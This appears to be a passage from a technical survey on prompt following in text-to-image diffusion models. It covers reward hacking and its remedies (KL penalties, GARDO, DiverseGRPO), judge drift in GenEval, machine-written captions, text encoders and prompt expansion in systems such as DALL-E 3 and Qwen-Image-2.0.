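Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents hacking or only postpones it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty at similar rewards, and found much the same recurring styles and missing backgrounds in both. In Zhang and Liu's comparison, however, only the model trained without the penalty put the same pale background in every picture. The two studies used different training methods, and the strength of the penalty probably matters too. It seems safest to assume that the penalty only delays hacking.

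Early stopping is simpler, and Black and colleagues relied on it, choosing the stopping point by eye. They cite research on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may work no better. Early stopping needs no setup, but someone has to look at the pictures, and training can end before the most valuable gains in prompt following. In Zhang and Liu's small training run on positions, the model learned to solve previously unsolved prompts mostly late in the run.

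### GARDO's selective penalty

He and colleagues argue that most pictures don't need a penalty, because the reward is right about them. GARDO penalizes only those whose reward looks suspicious. For each picture $x$ it computes

$$U(x)=w(\tilde R(x))-\tfrac12\big[w(\hat R_1(x))+w(\hat R_2(x))\big],$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward used in training, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and $w$ is the share of the batch that the picture beats on that score. Suppose a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on lettering but only 30% on looks and 40% on ImageReward. Then $U=0.90-0.35=0.55$, which suggests that the picture has paid for its lettering with everything else. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the highest $U$, about 10% of them.

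It also replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a fixed number of updates. An outdated reference would hold back improvements as well as damage. In the table above, this selective penalty reached the same GenEval score as unrestricted training, with less loss of visual quality. Both methods scored 77% on counting. When prompted for ten objects, a number outside the training range, the model trained with the selective penalty was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for unrestricted training and 1% for the original model.

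GARDO reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, since its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's. Longer training brings some of the damage back. In the lettering task, GARDO's text accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, but its GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, slightly below the original model's 0.63. Unrestricted training on lettering had lowered that score to 0.52, so a model can get worse at following other prompts as its lettering improves. GARDO also depends on other reward models to detect flaws that the main one misses. The aesthetic predictor is a doubtful choice, given how often it scored the flawed picture higher in the test by Hong and colleagues.

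### Nearly the same picture from every seed

A model can follow the prompt and draw well but still produce pictures that are too alike for a user who wants four different ideas. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Flow-GRPO training on a preference reward led to nearly identical faces, expressions and camera angles for prompts such as one for "a beautiful young woman". A reward that scores pictures one at a time can't detect this problem, because it shows only when pictures are compared.

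They explain the loss with a simple model. Suppose the pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, where kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$. Training then changes the shares roughly as

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

Kinds of picture with an above-average reward become more common, and the others become rarer. Suppose half the pictures initially show the dogs sitting, with an average reward of 1.0, and half show them running, with an average of 0.9. The odds in favour of sitting dogs grow as $e^{0.1t}$, so by $t=30$ they make up 95% of the pictures, and eventually the running dogs vanish, even though no user would care about such a small difference in reward. With a KL penalty and $\beta=0.5$, the ideal model would have odds of $e^{0.1/0.5}\approx1.22$, or 55% sitting dogs.

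Liu, Huang and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the variety between pictures arises in the first third of the denoising steps, when the layout forms. The usual KL penalty divides each step's change by the sampler's variance, which is largest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest where most of the variety arises. DiverseGRPO replaces it with the unscaled squared distance from the original model's step, applied only to the first four steps.

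Its other component is a bonus for unusual pictures. A program sorts the $N$ pictures for a prompt into groups that look alike and adds a multiple of $\sqrt{N/n}$ to the reward of each picture in a group of size $n$. If 20 of 24 pictures show sitting dogs and four show running dogs, the square root is about 1.1 for each sitting dog picture and 2.4 for each running dog picture.

DiverseGRPO increased the average perceptual distance between pictures by about 14% to 19% compared with Flow-GRPO, depending on the model and reward. CLIP scores for matching the prompt rose slightly, so there is no sign that prompt following got worse, though CLIP could easily miss a decline. The Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty, because it slowed them too much for a direct comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much DiverseGRPO adds beyond what an ordinary penalty provides.

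GARDO's variety bonus multiplies a picture's advantage by its distance from the most similar picture in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so a wrong picture gets no bonus for being unusual. The bonus raised variety above the original model's level while the GenEval score stayed at 0.95. He and colleagues measured variety with the same image features that the bonus uses, so the gain probably looks somewhat larger than it would to a person.

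### Training on real pictures as an anchor

Another way to keep a model from forgetting kinds of picture is data regularization, which continues its ordinary training on real pictures. This training averages over the real pictures, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's own, so a kind of picture that the model has almost stopped drawing barely affects the penalty. If the original model drew sitting and running dogs equally often, and the trained model draws running dogs only 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.64. It rises only to 0.69 if the trained model stops drawing running dogs altogether.

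A loss on real pictures corresponds to the divergence in the other direction. If half the real pictures show running dogs, that divergence is 1.6 when 1% of the model's pictures show them and 3.9 when 0.01% do, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The loss therefore heavily penalizes a model that stops drawing any kind of picture in the data.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, such a term restored much of the lost fidelity without lowering the reward, and ReFL includes a round of ordinary training for the same purpose. Neither study measured how much the images for a single prompt varied. Both used web captions, so giving this data too much weight could move the model back towards its old mistakes in following prompts.

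### Judges that fall behind

The remedies so far depend on researchers being able to tell when a model has improved, which is becoming harder to do with automatic judges. Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each of 553 GenEval pictures from eight models. The next table gives the percentage of pictures that passed for seven of the models, with the original short prompts.

| Model | GenEval's detector | People |
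|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| FLUX.1 dev (2024) | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel (2025) | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments grew from about 3 points to nearly 18 as models improved, enough to change how the models rank. Gemini ranks behind Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people rank it first. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. GenEval's detector was trained on photographs in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it, and in one newer picture it misidentified the table as a bench. GenEval's rule for positions also fails some correct pictures, such as one of a suitcase under a table, because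 the boxes around the two objects overlap.

A later audit found many more such errors. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for correcting pictures during generation, used GPT-5.5 to check 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them correct. Some of GPT-5.5's ratings may also be wrong, and the audit left out the pictures that GenEval had marked correct, so it doesn't measure how many of those were wrong.

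Drift is more harmful when the same detector also supplies the reward. Training then pushes the model away from correct pictures that the detector gets wrong and towards the views found in the detector's training data. Zhang and Liu's "purple bear" may be a small example, since only the model trained without a KL penalty learned to draw the kind of bear that the detector recognizes.

Vision-language models are more flexible judges, but they also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language model with VQAScore, which scores a picture by the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it shows the whole prompt. Each generation agreed well with people about image models older than itself and less well about newer ones. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of another trained judge, EvalMuse, making mistakes about negation and counting, though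 DynEval's developers chose these examples to show the advantages of their own judge.

Kamath and colleagues propose Soft-TIFA as a remedy. It asks a separate question about each element of the prompt and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right answers. If these are 0.95 for the dogs, 0.90 for their colour and 0.30 for their number, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.64, so one missing element lowers the score more. Given one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, and it drifted less across the three generations.

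Even so, its scores are not success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on GenEval 2 by this method, but people judged only 31.0% of its pictures entirely right. Kamath and colleagues think their judge may drift too, and recommend regularly checking automatic judges against people's judgments.

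## Other remedies, and what image models of 2025 and 2026 do

Published GenEval scores doubled between Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and Qwen-Image in 2025. Feedback training is only one possible reason. Over the same years, developers replaced web captions with detailed machine-written ones, adopted large language models as text encoders, and began running users' prompts through a language model before generating the image. All of these changes can improve prompt following without anyone judging generated images.

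### DALL-E 3 and machine-written captions

OpenAI built DALL-E 3, its 2023 image model, around better captions. Betker, Goh and colleagues point out in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that web captions rarely mention the sink in a kitchen, the colours of objects or the words shown in the image.

To fill these gaps, the researchers trained a captioner, a language model that predicts a description word by word from a picture's CLIP vector. After training on web captions, it left out details as people do. They therefore fine-tuned one version on short captions that name the main subject, and another on long captions that also cover the background, lettering, style and colours. They then used both versions to caption every picture in the training set.

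The main experiment compared three diffusion models that differed only in their training captions. One learned from web captions only, one from 95% short machine-written captions, and one from 95% long ones. Each was trained on about a billion pictures, counting repeats, and then generated 50,000 test pictures. Both models trained with machine-written captions had slightly higher CLIP scores than the web-caption model when the pictures were compared with ordinary captions, and much higher scores when they were compared with long descriptions.

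That second result partly reflects familiarity, at least for the model that had trained on long descriptions. CLIP also often fails to detect that a colour is on the wrong object, so the experiment is weak evidence about attribute binding. Still, the machine-written captions didn't hurt results on ordinary text, and a larger share of them always improved results. A mixture with only 65% machine-written captions did so badly that Betker and colleagues dropped it midway. For DALL-E 3, they kept 5% human captions in the mixture so that the model wouldn't pick up the captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a".

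Human raters preferred DALL-E 3 to Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and its lead was larger for prompt following than for style or coherence. But Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, which they did not test separately, so the lead cannot all be credited to captions.

DALL-E 3 also inherited its captioner's mistakes, much as a model trained with reinforcement learning inherits those of its reward model. It remained unreliable at following phrases such as "to the left of" because the captioner was unreliable about positions. The captioner also made up species names for flowers and birds, and DALL-E 3 had trouble drawing particular species.

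Developers in 2026 try to prevent such errors through the instructions they give the captioner. For *Lens* (2026), the captioner had to describe the main objects and their relationships, count the objects of each type if possible, and copy any lettering in its original language. The instructions in *SeFi-Image* (2026) rank accuracy above richness and tell the captioner to leave out anything it is unsure of. Each picture gets a long caption and a short one, and the short one should help the model handle short prompts. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the captioner for another model, Z-Image, reads all the text in a picture before describing the picture. The survey also reports that ByteDance attributes much of the improvement in prompt following and lettering in its Seedream 3.0 model to better training data.

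### Information and length

A longer caption isn't necessarily a more informative one. ByteDance's research group Seed separated the two in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, using a measure called grounded perplexity gain (GPG). A vision-language model reads the caption $y$ twice, once with the picture $I$ and once without it, and the measure adds up how much the picture helps it to predict each word:

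$$\mathrm{GPG}(y,I)=\sum_t m_t\big[\log p(y_t\mid I,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big].$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that carry content and 0 for the rest. If the model gives the word "two" in a caption a probability of 0.3 without the picture and 0.9 with it, the word adds $\ln 3\approx1.10$. A word that the model can easily predict without the picture adds almost nothing.

The second measure, effective detailness, compares the attributes in the caption with a list drawn up from the picture alone. With $P$ for the share of the caption's attributes that are right and $R$ for the share of the picture's attributes that the caption covers,

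$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

The measure penalizes invented details more than missing ones. A caption that is 90% right but covers half the picture scores 0.78, while one that covers 90% of the picture but is half right scores 0.55.

The Seed researchers then trained 15 copies of an image model on the same pictures for the same time, changing only the captions. Some copies had prose captions of different lengths. Others had structured captions, which list the scene, each object's attributes and position, and the relations between objects in labelled fields. Longer prose hardly changed the final denoising loss. Fuller structured captions lowered it, and across all 15 copies the loss followed the first measure closely:

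$$\text{loss}\approx0.4549-0.0000845\times\mathrm{GPG}.$$

The lower loss came with better pictures. For this test, Gemini 3 Pro rewrote each prompt in a structured format with the same fields as the model's training captions. The scores come from GenEval 2's Soft-TIFA method.

| Fields in the captions and prompts | Average length in tokens | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fields | 447 | 46.8 |
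| + boxes around objects | 542 | 48.7 |
| + scene | 647 | 49.7 |
| + changeable attributes | 803 | 52.9 |
| + depth and relationships | 1,062 | 55.2 |
| + photographic details | 1,374 | 57.7 |

The prompts became more detailed along with the captions, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. The researchers also trained each copy only once.

A larger experiment started from Qwen-Image, an image model from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The researchers retrained it together with a language model that writes its prompts, once with prose captions and once with structured ones. Both versions used the same pictures and computing budget. The prose version scored 56.2 on GenEval 2 and the structured version 72.5. In both versions the image network learned from captioned pictures, so rewards for its output can't explain the difference in scores. But the structured format also brings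 in extra information from specialised networks about poses, depth and outlines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of richer content from that of better organisation.

The complete system also scored 0.94 on the original GenEval. Flow-GRPO had raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.95 by using GenEval's own detector as the reward, so better captions and prompts can bring a strong model to about the same score.

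### Language models as text encoders

Most recent image models use a text encoder pretrained on huge amounts of ordinary text. Two Google teams disagreed about the value of this pretraining in 2022. The Imagen team found that larger pretrained encoders helped, while the Parti team found that pretraining the encoder made only a marginal difference.

Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*. Their Halcyon models generate a picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens and learn language only from the captions of about 100 million pictures. The next table compares models with different amounts of training on ordinary text. The measure is a Fréchet distance like FID, so lower is better.

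| Comparison | Less text training | More text training |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen, with a small or a large pretrained encoder | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Halcyon, without or with an added stage of text training | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3's network, starting from random or pretrained weights | 46.6 | 47.8 |

In the first row, replacing the small encoder with one that has 11 times as many parameters raised LlamaGen's GenEval score only from 28.5 to 30.5. In the last row, weights pretrained on 36 trillion tokens of text brought no benefit. A Halcyon model with 1.6 billion parameters also scored 53.5 on GenEval, compared with 43.2 for a diffusion model that used a pretrained Qwen3 encoder, although the two systems differ in much besides language training.

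This weakens the case that the language model itself explains better prompt following. But the last two comparisons in the table did not measure prompt following directly, and all the models were small and generated images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also measured the distances on captions from the same collection as the training captions. Pretraining could matter more for requests unlike most captions, such as one that depends on a historical fact.

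Qwen-Image's developers had other reasons to choose a language model. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the frozen encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, had already learned to relate text to pictures. It also accepts pictures as input, so the same system can edit them. The developers put a fixed instruction before every prompt to describe colours, quantities, lettering, sizes and spatial relationships. This presumably makes the encoder's vectors carry more of the information that older models lost.

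### A language model that fills in the prompt

A model trained on long captions does best with long prompts, which most users don't write. Betker and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 expand short prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company was also adding the model to ChatGPT, so that a language model could handle the user's request first.

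Expanding a prompt can make its meaning explicit. For "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter", GPT-4 described a person handing over a gigantic coin and a cashier returning a tiny pizza, so the image model did not have to infer which object was large.

Betker and colleagues measured the effect on the prompts of DrawBench. A vision-language model judged whether each picture matched the original, unexpanded prompt.

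| Model | Original prompts | Prompts expanded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL-E 3 gained about 11 points from expansion and the other two models about 4, which suggests that a model needs training on detailed captions to make full use of a detailed prompt. The judge did no better than chance on some tests, especially counting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

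Later systems reason about the request before they write the final prompt. In scores that the Seed researchers collected, adding a reasoning step to BAGEL, an open image model, raised its GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.88. Its score on WISE, which tests world knowledge, rose from 0.52 to 0.70. A step that recalls facts should help most on prompts that require such knowledge.

When the Seed researchers kept their image model fixed and changed only the language model that wrote its prompts, the score on GenEval++, a benchmark for compositional prompts, rose from 46.4% with the smallest language model (0.8 billion parameters) to 86.8% with the largest (397 billion). The smallest model often got stuck in repetitive reasoning and failed to produce a valid prompt, so its score exaggerates the range.

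They also let a second model inspect each picture and send criticisms back to the prompt writer for up to eight rounds. The trained prompt writer needed 2.3 rounds on average. Its score from an automatic judge for matching the request rose from 9.05 to 9.31 out of 10, and its score for structure, such as layout and how objects fit together, rose more, from 7.60 to 8.26.

### Two released systems

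The next table compares DALL-E 3 with *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen Team.

| Part of the system | DALL-E 3 (2023) | Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 95% machine-written | Machine-written, in four types: general, text-heavy, with background knowledge, and structured |
| Text encoder | T5 | Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, frozen |
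| Prompt expansion | GPT-4, following written instructions | A nine-billion-parameter language model trained for the task |
| Feedback training | Not covered in the paper | Reward models trained on human preferences, then GRPO |

The first Qwen-Image was trained on a different mixture of captions, which included some of the original web captions, such as titles and tags, alongside machine-written ones and blends of the two. Web captions are noisy, but they contain the names of plants and cartoon characters that a captioner may not recognize, and they prepare the model for short prompts.

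Qwen-Image-2.0's developers trained its prompt expander in two stages. First, a program removed details from detailed descriptions or made their wording more casual, and the expander learned to reverse these changes. The second stage used GRPO, with a frozen image generator making pictures from the candidate prompts. The rewards were based on how good the picture looked, how well it matched the request, and rules for the prompt's text. Promptist was trained in much the same two stages in 2022, but its reward mostly favoured looks.

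The image model has its own feedback training, in which separate reward models, each trained on human preferences, score an image's appearance, its match with the prompt and the realism of any people in it. The developers adjust the weights of the rewards during training so that none dominates. This is RLHF in the strict sense. Having a separate reward for prompt following avoids some of the problems with using a single overall preference.

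The published results don't show how much it helped. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* compares pictures from before and after reinforcement learning, without numbers, and describes the gains in generated pictures as better texture and realism. The evidence for the prompt expander also consists of example pictures. The developers report that the finished system ranked ninth in April 2026 on LMArena, a website where users vote between two pictures without knowing which model made them. Those votes measure general preference for the whole system.

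The developers' way of handling failures shows more clearly what they expect from each remedy. An automated system sorts failed pictures by likely cause. If the model lacks some knowledge, the system finds or creates more training data. If the model could have drawn the picture but misunderstood the wording, the system improves the prompt expander. Reinforcement learning handles only the cases in which the model's behaviour is at fault. *Lens* also has a set of prompts written for reinforcement learning, besides its 800 million captioned pictures.

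It is harder to separate the causes of good prompt following in closed models. Betker and colleagues don't describe how they trained DALL-E 3, so their paper doesn't show whether human feedback played a part. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scores well on GenEval, but the score doesn't show whether captions, prompt expansion or feedback is responsible, or even whether the model is a diffusion model.

### How much prompt engineering is left

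In 2022, keywords such as "trending on artstation" made pictures prettier by imitating the captions of admired artwork. Users should need them less now, because machine-written captions describe what a picture shows and developers train for looks directly. For example, the last supervised stage of Qwen-Image-2.0 uses pictures that people selected for their looks, and one of the model's rewards measures looks too. This is an inference from how developers build the models, not from tests of the keywords on 2026 models.

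Better evidence about rewording comes from TIIF-Bench, a test of prompt following that pairs each short prompt with a longer one that means the same. The Seed researchers list the following scores for models without prompt expansion.

| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| BAGEL | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Emu3.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |

Length made almost no difference to any of the four. The Seed researchers also gave five open models, including FLUX.1 dev, increasingly long prose prompts, and an automatic judge preferred each model's pictures from the shortest prompts to those from the longest. But in the audit by Kamath and colleagues, FLUX.1 dev did much better on longer versions of GenEval's prompts. GenEval's original prompts are unusually bare, and lengthening a prompt probably helps only if it makes the request clearer or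 closer to the model's training captions. Many products now rewrite prompts automatically, so their users may get this benefit without learning to write such prompts themselves.

Even with prompt expansion, the best model that Kamath and colleagues tested on GenEval 2 got at least part of most prompts wrong. Someone with a complicated request, such as four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, still needs to check the picture and may have to generate several.

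No model can guess details that exist only in the user's mind. In one of the examples that OpenAI gave GPT-4 to imitate, a request for a frog playing dominoes becomes a frog in a jacket and jeans, playing against an elderly raccoon in a forest. This may delight someone with no particular picture in mind, but someone who needs a plain frog for a children's worksheet has to say so, which is a different skill from knowing which keywords work well with a model. Even then, hidden prompt rewriting can add unwanted details, as it did in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, though newer rewriters may do less damage.

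Users can also add such details after seeing a first picture. In another of OpenAI's examples, the first description includes a sword with a blue glow. The user replies "make the light red", and GPT-4 changes only the glow. ByteDance's structured prompts go further by letting a user change one field, such as an object's position or material, and regenerate the picture with much of the composition intact. Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts an existing picture and an instruction to change it. If the first picture shows one green dog, the user can ask for a second one in ordinary words.
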